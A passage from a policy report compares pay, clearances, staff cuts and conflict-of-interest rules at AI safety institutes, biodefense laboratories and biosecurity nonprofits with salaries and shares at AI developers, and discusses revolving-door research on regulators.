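Hysen told Congress that clearances also sometimes determined how quickly DHS could bring in cyber staff. He wanted to drop the requirement for people who would never handle classified material and make more use of faster interim clearances. DHS had already cut the time it took to accept another agency's vetting from 11 days to seven, according to Government Executive (2024), but this helps only people who already have a clearance.

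It is hard to say how long the scarcest specialists wait. GAO, the congressional audit agency, found inconsistent and duplicate job titles in the department's vetting records for one of CISA's priority positions. It recommended that the next vetting system be able to track priority jobs separately.

A long wait for a security clearance can cost a candidate as much as a low salary. An out-of-work security researcher who turned down a $320,000 job at an AI developer and waited six months for a clearance would lose $160,000, more than the grade 13 hacker's starting annual salary. Most candidates would lose much less because they would stay in their current job while they waited, but they would still have to plan around a job they might not get.

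### Staff cuts at CISA

CISA's staff fell from about 3,400 in January 2025 to about 2,400 a year later. We can learn very little from this drop about whether its pay was too low, because the administration wanted a smaller agency.

Dismissals account for a small part of the fall in CISA's workforce. In February 2025 DHS fired about 130 CISA employees who were on probation. The next month a federal court ordered the government to reinstate them, and CISA put them on paid leave. Many more employees left through government programs to reduce the workforce, including early retirement and deferred resignation with months of paid leave. These departures were formally voluntary, but many who accepted must have feared losing their jobs anyway. DHS also marked some employees across the department for reassignment to immigration and border agencies. There are no public figures for how many people left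 CISA because a company offered them more money.

The cuts exposed a weakness in the DHS pay system. Its recruits may have to serve three years of probation, compared with a one-year trial period at CAISI, so a specialist hired at a high salary for badly needed skills could be among the easiest people to fire.

CISA was still recruiting from December 2025 to February 2026, when it accepted applications from graduates of a government cyber scholarship program, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces Participation in the CyberCorps Scholarship for Service*. New graduates can fill vacancies, but they will take years to replace experienced staff.

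### Higher pay and slow hiring

In a 60-day drive in 2021, before it could offer higher pay, DHS hired almost 300 cyber staff and made another 500 tentative offers, according to ITPro's *DHS beats expectations with cyber security hiring spree*. The new system hired fewer people in its first two and a half years. The comparison is imperfect because the drive had the secretary's personal backing and its recruits did not have to pass the new tests. Still, the drive shows that hundreds of people would accept the old salaries when the department made hiring a priority.

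Federal News Network's *Upswing in direct hire helps DoD fill cyber workforce gaps* reports that Mark Gorak, a senior official responsible for the Pentagon's cyber workforce, considered direct-hire authority the most important tool in the Cyber Excepted Service, though he thought pay had helped too. DOD News' *As Part of Cyber Workforce Development, DOD Lowers Time-to-Hire for Civilians* reports that hiring a civilian for a cyber job took 79 days on average in late 2024, or 73 including the Cyber Excepted Service, against a government target of 80. The civilian vacancy rate had fallen but was still 16.2%, according to MeriTalk.

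A higher salary can change a candidate's mind only if the candidate gets an offer. By May 2024, about 156 people DHS had offered jobs under its new system had not started work. Even if all of them had declined because of pay, which is very unlikely since some were probably still waiting for clearance, better offers would have raised total hires to only about 345, compared with the 2,000 the department expected. Higher salaries might also have attracted stronger applicants, but DHS would still have had to test and vet them.

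The pay cap probably matters more at CAISI, which needs a few dozen people with rare skills, many of them senior enough for a developer to offer them $300,000 or more. A higher cap could decide whether those senior people apply. But CAISI would be unwise to copy the DHS system, which took seven years to build. The House bill's 15 higher-paid posts would be much simpler to set up, and CAISI could start filling them as soon as it had the money.

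## Pay at biodefense laboratories and biosecurity nonprofits

An experienced biologist at an American biodefense laboratory might earn between about $98,000 and $223,000 a year, depending largely on who runs the laboratory and where it is. The Pentagon pays a supplement to people who can break into computer networks, but its main laboratory for medical biodefense has advertised for a biosafety expert at ordinary federal rates. Private contractors run several other laboratories for the government and do not have to follow the federal pay scale. Nonprofits can set their own salaries if they can find the funding.

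### The Army's laboratory

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies dangerous pathogens and develops defenses against them. USAMRIID's *Microbiologist (Biosafety)* (2026) offered $121,785 to $187,093 for someone to inspect its laboratories and train staff to use the pressurized suits required for the most dangerous work. The institute groups federal grades into pay bands, as NIST does, and this band covers grades 13 and 14. The bottom of the range is 1% above the 2025 Washington salary for the first step of grade 13. That matches the general federal raise, so the offer does not seem to include extra pay for scarce skills.

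USAMRIID told applicants that anyone already earning a salary within the band would get no immediate raise, so moving there from another federal job may not increase pay. The job was open only to certain groups, mainly current and former federal employees, veterans, military spouses and some defense contractors' staff.

The successful candidate must accept vaccinations, random drug tests, ongoing reliability checks and three years of probation, and may have to work nights and holidays. A biologist at an AI developer can do much of their work at a computer. For some people, that difference will matter as much as the salary, although others become microbiologists because they want to work in a laboratory.

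### Title 42

The health agencies can pay scientists more than the Army can. Title 42 of the US Code lets the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) appoint scientists outside the normal civil service rules, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) all do so. The National Academies' *Title 42 in Other Federal Agencies* (2024) counted 3,940 people in these posts at NIH in fiscal year 2023, about a fifth of its staff. HHS capped their base salaries at $350,000 and total pay at $400,000.

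On paper, then, NIH could match the $300,000 to $320,000 that Anthropic offers a biological safety scientist. Its own pay bands for staff scientists stop much lower. Winter (2024), in *Staff Scientist Town Hall*, set out the bands that applied that year:

| NIH post | Type of appointment | Salary band, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff Scientist 1, first tier | Temporary, renewable | $80,354–$163,783 |
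| Staff Scientist 1, second tier | Temporary, renewable | $163,784–$191,900 |
| Staff Scientist 2 | Indefinite | $191,901–$216,000 |

The top salary in the second tier equaled the pay cap for ordinary federal employees at the time. Only scientists in the top post, who must be nationally or internationally recognized experts, could earn more than the cap, by at most $24,100. NIH therefore uses Title 42 mainly to hire staff scientists flexibly, and pays only a few of them more than an ordinary agency could. It can also use Title 42 to hire people who are not US citizens, which CAISI cannot do.

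Winter reported that raises within the bands were limited to 2% each spring for temporary staff scientists and 4% for indefinite ones, plus up to 8% after a successful review every four years or more. NIH can approve a larger raise in exceptional circumstances. A scientist with an offer from an AI developer might qualify, but would have to wait for managers to justify the exception.

Scientists without Title 42 posts earn ordinary federal salaries. NIH's *Biologist Job* (2026) offered $111,147 to $158,322 for a grade 13 biologist in Maryland or North Carolina. A 2016 law let federal health agencies hire biomedical researchers at up to $400,000, but more than three years later they had still not used it, according to Government Executive's *HHS Has Yet to Use Four-Year-Old Authorities to Hire 2,000 Biomedical Researchers* (2020).

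Title 42 also offers less security than a permanent federal job. Terms last up to five years, and agencies used to renew them routinely. *Skilled scientists at these government agencies are quietly being let go* (Rogin, 2025) cites union representatives who said that, from February 2025, scientists whose terms expired could not get them renewed. Some at NIH received short extensions at the last minute. HHS said it was "not pursuing mass dismissals of working scientists."

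Three heads of neuroscience laboratories came within a day of losing their jobs that March. NIH had put them on unpaid leave instead of considering their renewals, and it extended their appointments after outside advisers wrote to the agency and senators, according to The Transmitter's *Acting NIH director extends appointments for senior neuroscientists on administrative leave*. A virologist choosing between NIH and a drug company would now have to consider that excellent reviews might not lead to a new term.

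NIH has lost more than 4,400 staff, about a fifth of its workforce, since the start of 2025, according to Government Executive (2026). Some of the losses were clearly political. The administration pushed out eight of the top ten officials at NIH's infectious disease institute, according to Scientific American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders*. In the fall of 2026, the institute was still using Title 42 to recruit, and sought a *Chief, Virology Branch* at a salary "commensurate with their experience." Higher pay might help it fill that post, but would do little to attract candidates who expect to be forced out.

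### Porton Down

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) both study dangerous pathogens at Porton Down, near Salisbury. They pay much less than the American laboratories. In mid-2026, Dstl advertised a Senior Computational Biologist job, helping to identify pathogens from their genetic sequences, with a salary of £40,224 to £45,545. Dstl would also contribute £11,652 to the pension of someone at the bottom of the range, bringing the package to almost £52,000.

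UKHSA's *Senior Scientist* offered slightly more, at £41,983 to £48,128, to lead work on laboratory models of virus infections. But outside recruits normally start at the bottom of the scale, and the agency makes exceptions only for people who can show they already earn more. UKHSA's *Senior Project Team Leader*, one grade higher, offered £56,185 to £66,581.

These salaries are close to AISI's base salaries for Levels 3 to 5. Almost all of the difference in total pay comes from AISI's technical allowance. A UKHSA team leader at the bottom of the scale who moved to AISI at Level 5 would go from £56,185 to at least £105,000, a raise of 87%, without leaving the civil service.

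The British government has therefore created a competitor for its own biodefense laboratories. Dstl's computational biologist post requires Developed Vetting, as does AISI's virologist post, and Dstl accepts only UK nationals without a second nationality. Its staff are among the few biologists who already hold the clearance AISI needs. If AISI recruits one of them to test models, the government loses someone who can identify a pathogen during an attack. Seconding scientists between the two would avoid some of this loss, although Dstl would still have to cover their work while they were away.

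### Laboratories that contractors run

The US Department of Energy owns the Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia and Pacific Northwest laboratories but hires contractors to run them. Homeland Security has a similar arrangement for the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), which the Battelle National Biodefense Institute has operated since 2006. Scientists at these laboratories work for the contractors, so they are not subject to the federal General Schedule or its pay cap, and they do not earn a federal pension. Los Alamos instead matches employees' contributions to a personal retirement account up to 6% of salary and adds another 3.5%.

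The government still has some control over pay because it reimburses the contractor for it. Contractors can charge only for compensation that is reasonable for the work, and the Energy Department reviews its laboratories' plans for annual raises. Federal law also limits how much a contractor can charge for any one employee, but the limit is above $600,000, far more than these laboratories offer biologists. If a laboratory wanted to pay $300,000 to keep a virologist, its budget would be a bigger obstacle than the federal limit.

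Contractor-run laboratories do not all pay well. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Immunology* advert offered $175,530 to $222,564 for a scientist to study how the body responds to new biological threats. BNBI's *Sr. Research Scientist, Aerobiology (#1898)* (2026) offered $98,157 to $162,173 to lead research at NBACC on how pathogens spread through the air. The NBACC job required a bachelor's degree and ten years' experience, or a master's and eight, but its highest salary was about $13,000 below Livermore's lowest.

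NBACC and USAMRIID are both at Fort Detrick. The midpoint of NBACC's range is about $130,000, which is $24,000 less than the midpoint for the Army's biosafety microbiologist. The jobs are different, but the gap suggests that scientists can earn less when they are taken off the federal pay scale. Livermore's higher salaries are probably due more to its location on the edge of the San Francisco Bay Area, where it competes with technology and biotechnology companies.

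Pay at EMSL, a research facility at Pacific Northwest, falls between NBACC's and Livermore's. In 2025 EMSL offered $109,400 to $174,800 for work combining computational biology with laboratory automation. BNBI's *Assistant Principal Investigator, Genomics/Bioinformatics #1870* (2025) advertised another job at NBACC for $85,354 to $141,020.

Livermore does not seem to pay extra for a security clearance. The immunologist needs a Q clearance, the Energy Department's equivalent of top secret. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Antibody Engineering & Directed Evolution* (2026) had the same salary range but required neither clearance nor US citizenship. The immunologist's job depends on project funding, which the laboratory expected to last at least four years. The job cannot exceed six years unless the person already has permanent status there.

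### Nonprofits and their funders

The main biosecurity nonprofits differ in size and purpose. SecureBio and RAND both test AI models, but RAND is a much larger research organization. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is part of a university. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), based in Washington, works on biological as well as nuclear threats and helped create the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva. IBBIS works on ways to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA.

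Biosecurity nonprofits cannot offer employees shares, because charities have no owners. US tax law also limits pay at charities to "reasonable compensation," meaning what similar organizations would normally pay for similar work. If a charity pays its director $400,000 when $300,000 would be reasonable, the director owes a tax of $25,000 on the excess. The director must also return the extra $100,000 or face a further tax of $200,000.

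This rule does little to explain low pay among scientists. The penalty applies to people with substantial influence over the charity, which most staff virologists do not have. A board can also use company salaries as evidence that its own are reasonable. If a charity can show that AI developers pay $310,000 for the same work, the rule would not normally stop it from paying that much, though it would still need a donor willing to cover the cost.

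Government grants can impose a stricter limit. NIH's *Guidance on Salary Limitation for Grants and Cooperative Agreements FY 2026* caps the salary that recipients can charge to a grant at $228,000 a year. Recipients can pay more, but the extra must come from non-HHS funds, according to HWS's *HHS Salary Rate Limit Policy*, written for a college that receives such grants. HHS also limits the salaries it will cover under its contracts.

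If a nonprofit pays a scientist $310,000 and the scientist spends half their time on an NIH project, the grant can cover only $114,000 of the $155,000 salary for that time. The nonprofit has to find the other $41,000 elsewhere, as well as the $155,000 for the rest of the scientist's time. A philanthropist's grant usually has no such limit, so organizations that rely on private donors have more freedom to set pay.

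Biosecurity nonprofits depend on a small number of donors. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has funded SecureBio, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, NTI's biosecurity work and RAND. If it changed its priorities, several of these employers might have to cut jobs at once, and a biologist laid off by one might find that the others had stopped hiring. A permanent raise is risky for a charity whose grants last two or three years. Raising the pay of 20 scientists by $100,000 each would cost $2 million a year, before benefits, and the charity would have to persuade its donors to keep paying.

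Tax returns show little about what these scientists earn. American charities have to report pay for their directors, officers and highest-paid employees, which leaves out most junior and mid-career researchers. Johns Hopkins files as a whole university, so its surgeons and senior administrators are more likely to appear than its biosecurity researchers. NIH's limit on salaries paid from its grants is only a rough guide to the most a nonprofit biologist might earn from them, and many probably earn much less.

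### The size of the gap

Each ratio in the table is the midpoint of an AI developer's salary range divided by the midpoint of another employer's range. The developer midpoints are $310,000 for Anthropic's biological safety scientist and $239,200 for OpenAI's biosafety specialist. The nonprofit row uses the NIH grant limit, and the Dstl row converts pounds to dollars at $1.33 per pound.

| Employer | Job or limit | Salary | Anthropic pays | OpenAI pays |
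|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMRIID, government-run | Biosafety microbiologist | $121,785–$187,093 | 2.0 times as much | 1.5 times |
| Dstl, government-run | Senior computational biologist | £40,224–£45,545 | 5.4 times | 4.2 times |
| Livermore, contractor-run | Immunologist | $175,530–$222,564 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| NBACC, contractor-run | Senior research scientist | $98,157–$162,173 | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |
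| Nonprofit | NIH grant limit | $228,000 | 1.4 times | 1.0 times |

The Dstl ratios overstate how much most Dstl scientists could gain by moving to either developer, because both developers' jobs are in the US. A British biologist would need a visa and would pay American prices for housing and health care. AISI is a more realistic alternative for most Dstl scientists.

An American biologist who moves to an AI company can gain little in base salary, or even lose some. OpenAI's range starts at $158,400, about $17,000 below the bottom of Livermore's. A Livermore immunologist offered a salary near OpenAI's minimum would need the shares to come out ahead. OpenAI asks for at least eight years of relevant experience, so some of its recruits would be senior enough to earn more than the Livermore post pays.

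Shares make the gap much wider. In the earlier example of an Anthropic biologist with an $800,000 grant over four years, the package averaged $510,000 a year if the share price did not change. That is 2.6 times the midpoint at Livermore and 3.3 times the midpoint at USAMRIID. The salary ratios are more reliable because the size of the grant was an assumption, but they leave out shares, the part of the package that these laboratories are least able to match.

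### Is the gap wider for biologists than for engineers?

Los Alamos National Laboratory seems to set pay by level rather than by field, even though biologists' pay in government and universities has long been modest. Its *Research Engineer (Scientist 1/2)* posting offered $106,400 to $176,000 at the Scientist 2 level for someone to build and evaluate AI systems. Its *Welding/Brazing Research & Development Scientist 2* posting, for a metallurgist, offered the same range. The laboratory's biologists are on the same ladder, as in its *Genomics & Bioinformatics Scientist (Scientist 2/3)* posting. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also uses the same job codes for biologists and for scientists in its engineering division, including in its *Computational Protein Design Scientist* posting (2026).

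If Los Alamos pays a biologist and an engineer the same, any difference between their gaps must come from what the developers offer:

| Developer's job | Midpoint of salary range | Compared with Los Alamos Scientist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological safety scientist | $310,000 | 2.2 times as much |
| Anthropic, AI safety research and engineering | $327,500 | 2.3 times |
| OpenAI, biosafety specialist | $239,200 | 1.7 times |
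| OpenAI, researcher on risk mitigations | $370,000 | 2.6 times |

The pay gap is wider for engineers than for biologists at both developers, but the difference is large at OpenAI and too small to mean much at Anthropic. Matching seniority more closely would probably increase the difference at OpenAI. A biologist with the eight years of experience that OpenAI requires might be a Scientist 3 at Los Alamos and earn more there than this comparison assumes, narrowing the gap for biologists.

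Where a public employer pays technical staff extra, the pay gap with AI companies can be smaller for security staff than for biologists. With the Pentagon's cyber supplement, a grade 13 hacker in Washington starts at $154,573, compared with $121,785 for USAMRIID's microbiologist. The lowest salary for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team researcher is 2.1 times the hacker's, while the lowest for its biologist is 2.5 times the microbiologist's. But Anthropic's security salaries rise much further, so the gap at the midpoint of the salary ranges is larger for the hacker, at 2.3 times, than for the microbiologist, at 2.0 times. The hacker's figure uses the lower of Anthropic's two advertised ranges for the security job.

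In most of these comparisons, engineers therefore face a wider proportional pay gap than biologists. Biologists may face the wider gap at the start of a federal career, because the government pays a supplement for hacking skills and does not seem to pay one for expertise in pathogens. A public employer that put all its extra money into engineers' pay would be addressing the wider gap in most cases, but could make its biologists' pay look worse beside their colleagues' pay.

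### Moves to developers and paid testing

AI developers are looking for people from biodefense. OpenAI wants its biosafety specialist to have deep expertise in a field such as biodefense or public health security, and values professional casework on how people make weapons. The job is remote within the US, so a scientist at Fort Detrick could take it without moving. Anthropic's biological safety scientist has to work partly from an office in San Francisco or New York.

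There is weaker evidence that people have actually moved to AI companies. The clearest is the RAND job advert that lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the employers its former staff have joined. RAND presented this as a reason to apply, and it may well be one, because a junior researcher might accept a lower salary for a few years if the job could lead to one at an AI developer. RAND did not say how many had left or whether they were biologists.

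Many scientists leave government for reasons unrelated to AI. KFF Health News' *The People — And Research — Lost in the NIH Exodus* described a researcher, Dulebohn, who left NIH in September 2025 because the work had begun to feel insecure. Dulebohn was considering a full-time real estate career with less stress and better pay. Counting every departure from a biodefense laboratory as a loss to AI companies would exaggerate the companies' effect.

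Developers can also use these scientists' expertise without hiring them. In 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a partnership to study how well AI models could help people do biology in a real laboratory. In 2025, OpenAI published results from SecureBio, which had tested ChatGPT agent for biological risk. OpenAI's biosafety specialist looks for more outside experts to work with. A scientist might be able to earn money from the company's bounty program while keeping a public job, if the employer's rules on outside work allow it.

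Paid testing could help an organization keep its biologists. The immunologist's job at Livermore lasts as long as its project funding, and a contract with a developer could extend a post like that by a year or two. The work would also give the scientist experience with unreleased models, which is hard to get in government. A nonprofit with several such contracts would depend less on its donors.

The risk is that the laboratory would come to depend on the developers instead. If it needs a company's next contract to pay three virologists, it has a reason to judge that company's model leniently. The work also introduces the developer to people it might want to hire, and gives them the AI experience they lacked. Contracts with several developers would reduce the laboratory's dependence on any one of them. A promise by developers not to recruit the testers for a year might reduce the loss of staff,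 but it would also limit the scientists' choices.

AI companies also support biodefense outside of testing contracts. In May 2026, OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense, a program to help trusted developers build new defenses against pandemics and biological attacks, according to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*. Such a program might make a public laboratory's biologists more productive, but the laboratory would still have to pay them enough to stay.

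## Who moves, what moving costs, and how much pay matters

Experts move between frontier developers and government in both directions, and pay explains only some of the moves. People who leave a developer for a safety institute usually take a pay cut. Several of the best-known people to leave AISI went to nonprofits.

### From developers to government

Jade Leung left OpenAI, where Leung was governance lead, in 2023 to become AISI's chief technology officer, as Markson reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). Leung very probably earned less at AISI, whose adverts that year offered at most £135,000 and no shares, although neither employer has published Leung's pay. But the move brought influence, as Leung also became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, with direct access to the prime minister and a half-time role in Downing Street.

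Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI in April 2024, and AISI later listed him as its chief scientist. Leung and Irving both took senior public jobs that have no close equivalent at a company, so their choices are weak evidence of what an ordinary research engineer would accept.

Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, nearly made the same move in April 2026, as director of CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the hiring paperwork, whereas the Associated Press described a firing. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions.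 Whatever the reason, a higher salary would not have kept Burns in the job.

### From government to nonprofits and developers

Irving left AISI in 2026, citing family reasons, and founded a nonprofit called Sequent Research with former AISI colleagues. They renamed it Resolution two weeks after the launch (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Its founding researchers came from AISI's Alignment Team, which had run a £30 million research program, and from the research group Timaeus. Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

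Resolution can afford to compete for people. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The full grant is worth about £120 million, almost two years of AISI's budget. AISI therefore has to compete with well-funded nonprofits as well as companies, and it may lose researchers to nonprofits who would never work for a developer.

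Other people have left AISI without joining a developer. Peter Wallich, a senior adviser on AI risk, went to the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety nonprofit. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create AISI, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

The clearest example of a move from a safety institute to a developer is Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, who left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterward. It is hard to isolate the effect of pay because she left in the same month as the mass dismissals of probationary staff.

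Some developer staff worked in government before the institutes existed. Willison (2026) notes that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, was a special adviser to Boris Johnson on AI, science and technology policy. Developers also hire politicians. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak has taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft, and former chancellor George Osborne works for OpenAI. Companies presumably want such people for their contacts and knowledge of government, so these jobs are weak evidence about the market for virologists.

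All these moves made the news because the people were senior or well known. A biologist who leaves Porton Down for OpenAI would probably get no coverage.

### Exit rates

AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office do not publish exit rates, the share of their staff who leave each year. The nearest British figure comes from a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, which gives 148 departures from AISI's parent department between its creation in 2023 and the spring of 2024 at the latest. The answer does not count AISI separately, and it omits the average number of staff, which is needed to calculate a rate.

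Even a published exit rate for AISI could be misleading. If ten of its roughly 200 staff left in a year, the rate would be a healthy 5%, even if all ten came from one team of 25 and that team lost 40% of its people.

There are better figures for developers. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, measured how many of the people each company had hired in the previous two years were still there, and Nolan reported the results in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (2025):

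| Company | Recent hires who had stayed, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

If everyone in Anthropic's group had joined exactly two years earlier, 80% retention would mean that about 11% left each year. Most had joined more recently, so the actual annual rate must have been higher, and OpenAI's must have been above 18%. An AISI researcher who leaves after a 24-month appointment is therefore doing much the same as many people at companies that pay several times as much.

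SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. OpenAI was reportedly offering some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus $20 million or more in extra equity, to stop them from joining another rival. Nolan attributed Anthropic's appeal partly to its culture and commitment to safety. But Anthropic's shares were rising quickly in value, and people who moved there for the mission may also have expected to get rich.

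### What someone gives up by leaving a developer

Employees who leave early can lose all of their shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, told Axios that the first shares would have vested two months later (*Scoop*, 2026). Coxon did not take a government job, but a researcher who did so at the same point would lose just as much. The biologist in the earlier example, whose $800,000 grant vests by a quarter each year, would gain $200,000 by staying those two months.

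Suppose instead that the biologist leaves Anthropic after two years and joins CAISI at the 2026 pay cap. Over the next two years, the move would cost:

| Lost over two years | Share price unchanged | Share price halves |
|---|---|---|
| Salary ($310,000 less $197,200, twice) | $225,600 | $225,600 |
| Shares that would have vested | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $625,600 | $425,600 |

Even if CAISI could match the salary, it would remove only about a third of the loss in the middle column.

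The loss matters less to people who are already rich. Many of the Anthropic employees who became millionaires when the company went public could live comfortably on a government salary. But they may not be able to count on the full value of their shares. Anthropic's shares had fallen below the $83 offer price by November 24, 2026, and dropped another 8% the next day, according to *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026).

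### American rules on officials' shares

A wealthy AI company employee who joins CAISI has a different problem, because owning company shares can rule out some of the work. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for officials to take a substantial part in a government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. A scientist who owns Anthropic shares could not normally test an Anthropic model. Testing an OpenAI model might also be prohibited if a bad result would predictably help Anthropic, and CAISI's ethics lawyers would have to decide.

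The rules generally let an official work on a matter involving a company while owning up to $15,000 of its shares, which is about 180 Anthropic shares at the offer price. The exemption covers only publicly traded shares, so before November 2026 it did not help anyone who held Anthropic stock, and it still does not help people with shares in OpenAI, which remains private.

An official with a larger holding can stay out of the affected work (recusal) or ask the agency for a waiver. Recusal works well in a large department, where a colleague can take over, but badly for a specialist at a center with a few dozen staff, because only a handful of companies make the models that most need testing.

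Selling the shares removes the conflict of interest but can lead to a large tax bill, so Congress lets officials defer the tax. They must get a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before selling, then put the proceeds into Treasury securities or broad investment funds within 60 days.

Someone who sold $2 million of shares that cost them $100,000 could owe as much as 23.8% in federal tax on the $1.9 million gain, or about $452,000. With a certificate, they would owe nothing until they sold the new investments. This could give an employee who was nervous about having so much money in one company a financial reason to join the government.

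The certificate defers tax on capital gains but not the income tax an employee owes when stock units vest or when they exercise most kinds of options. Special government employees cannot use it. A recruit who is not yet allowed to sell their shares after a stock market listing would have to avoid their former employer's models until they can.

Unvested shares are harder to deal with, since the owner would still gain if the developer did well. The developer could let the shares vest early when the person leaves. But if it makes a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning that the person is going into government, the new official must generally stay out of matters involving the company for two years. The developer also cannot top up the official's salary once they start work. Even a recruit with no shares should normally avoid matters involving a former employer for a year after leaving,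 unless the agency decides otherwise.

These rules would have applied to Burns. Neither the Commerce Department's statement on the appointment nor Mitchell's report mentions shares, so there is no good basis for thinking that Burns lost the job because of a holding in Anthropic. The question of shareholdings will come up again whenever CAISI recruits from a developer.

### British rules and the Clifford case

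British rules leave more to managers' judgment. Civil servants must declare any shares whose value their work could affect, and their department can tell them to sell the shares or change their duties. Britain has no equivalent of the certificate of divestiture, so a researcher whose department ordered a sale could owe capital gains tax of up to 24% on the profit.

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic in September 2026 tested how much recusal can achieve. Clifford had built the task force that became AISI, had advised the prime minister on AI, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. He planned to remain ARIA's chair while managing Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America, but resigned the same month.

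The government had approved the arrangement. ARIA's parent department reviewed it and agreed that Clifford would withdraw from any business where the two roles might conflict, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. ARIA was already an Anthropic customer, but the company said that Clifford had no part in their commercial discussions, which ARIA's executives handled with outside lawyers.

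Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what would prevent Clifford from sharing commercially valuable information, even by accident, and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve.

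Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA five days after joining Anthropic, saying he did not want the new job to distract from the agency's work. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. He agreed to the government's request to stay until November 6 while it looked for a successor. Nobody has accused him of doing anything improper.

The case is a warning for AISI, even though Clifford was not a tester and nothing suggests that pay was the issue at ARIA. The department considered recusal sufficient, but the arrangement ended within a week of drawing public attention. Ministers may now be more cautious about letting people hold public and company posts at once. The government would then lose one way to get part-time work from experts it cannot afford to employ full time.

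### Rules on later jobs

American law restricts what former officials do for a new employer more than where they work. A CAISI scientist could leave on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. Section 207 of the same title would then permanently bar them from trying to influence the government on Anthropic's behalf over any specific matter they had personally worked on. They could still advise their new colleagues in private. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency, but this rule would not normally apply to technical staff on capped salaries.

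The stricter limits apply before an official leaves. An official who begins job talks with a developer must stop working on matters that affect that company, which could reveal the official's plans in a small testing team.

The UK's Business Appointment Rules can require civil servants to get approval for an outside job they take within two years of leaving. For people below the senior grades, the period is usually one year, and the rules apply mainly to jobs that raise a particular concern, such as the person having seen confidential commercial information about the new employer's competitors. This concern probably applies to many AISI testers, who examine unreleased models from several companies. The department can impose a waiting period or limit what the person does in the new job. A three-month wait for a £250,000 post would cost a researcher £62,500 in salary if they had no other work.

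Nolan reported that Google DeepMind kept some of its researchers from joining competitors for six to 12 months while continuing to pay their normal salary. AISI could ask for the same protection, but it would have to use money it needs for testing to pay people who weren't working.

### Would a tester go easy on a future employer?

The worry behind these rules is that officials who hope to join a company will treat it gently. A more optimistic theory is that they might be unusually thorough, to impress a company that wants to hire capable people.

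*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) compared these theories using 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The study measured how tough each outcome was, for instance by whether the regulator had named the company's chief executive as a defendant. On average, lawyers who later left for private law firms had been tougher than those who stayed, but lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

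*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators from published résumés. More regulators moved to the private sector during periods of intense enforcement. This is hard to reconcile with regulators trading leniency for jobs, since banks would have been rewarding strictness. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi thought it more likely that banks wanted staff who understood the rules. Regulators would then have a reason to keep the rules complicated, because that makes their knowledge more valuable.

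Patent examiners are a less reassuring example. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The extra patents appeared to be lower quality.

AI testers resemble the patent examiners more than the SEC's lawyers in their choice of employers. The lawyers mostly left for law firms, of which there are hundreds, but a tester who wants to work on the most capable models has only a few possible employers and may have tested models from all of them. Unlike an examiner, a tester can show skill by finding a serious weakness in a company's safeguards, which is good evidence that they could do the same job on its red team. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay well for that work.

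Testers probably depend much less on the good opinion of the developer they are testing when outsiders can see their work. A tester who publishes a clever attack can impress every developer, including competitors of the company whose model failed. Now that CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, the developer under test may be the only company that knows how good the tester was, which gives the tester more reason to please it. Publishing more results would help CAISI's staff build their careers and make leniency easier to spot.

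Lucca and colleagues also found that more regulators left during booms, and that highly educated staff stayed for shorter periods as time went on. If AI testers behave the same way, the fall in technology shares in late 2026 could make it somewhat easier for public employers to keep staff.

### Field experiments on public pay

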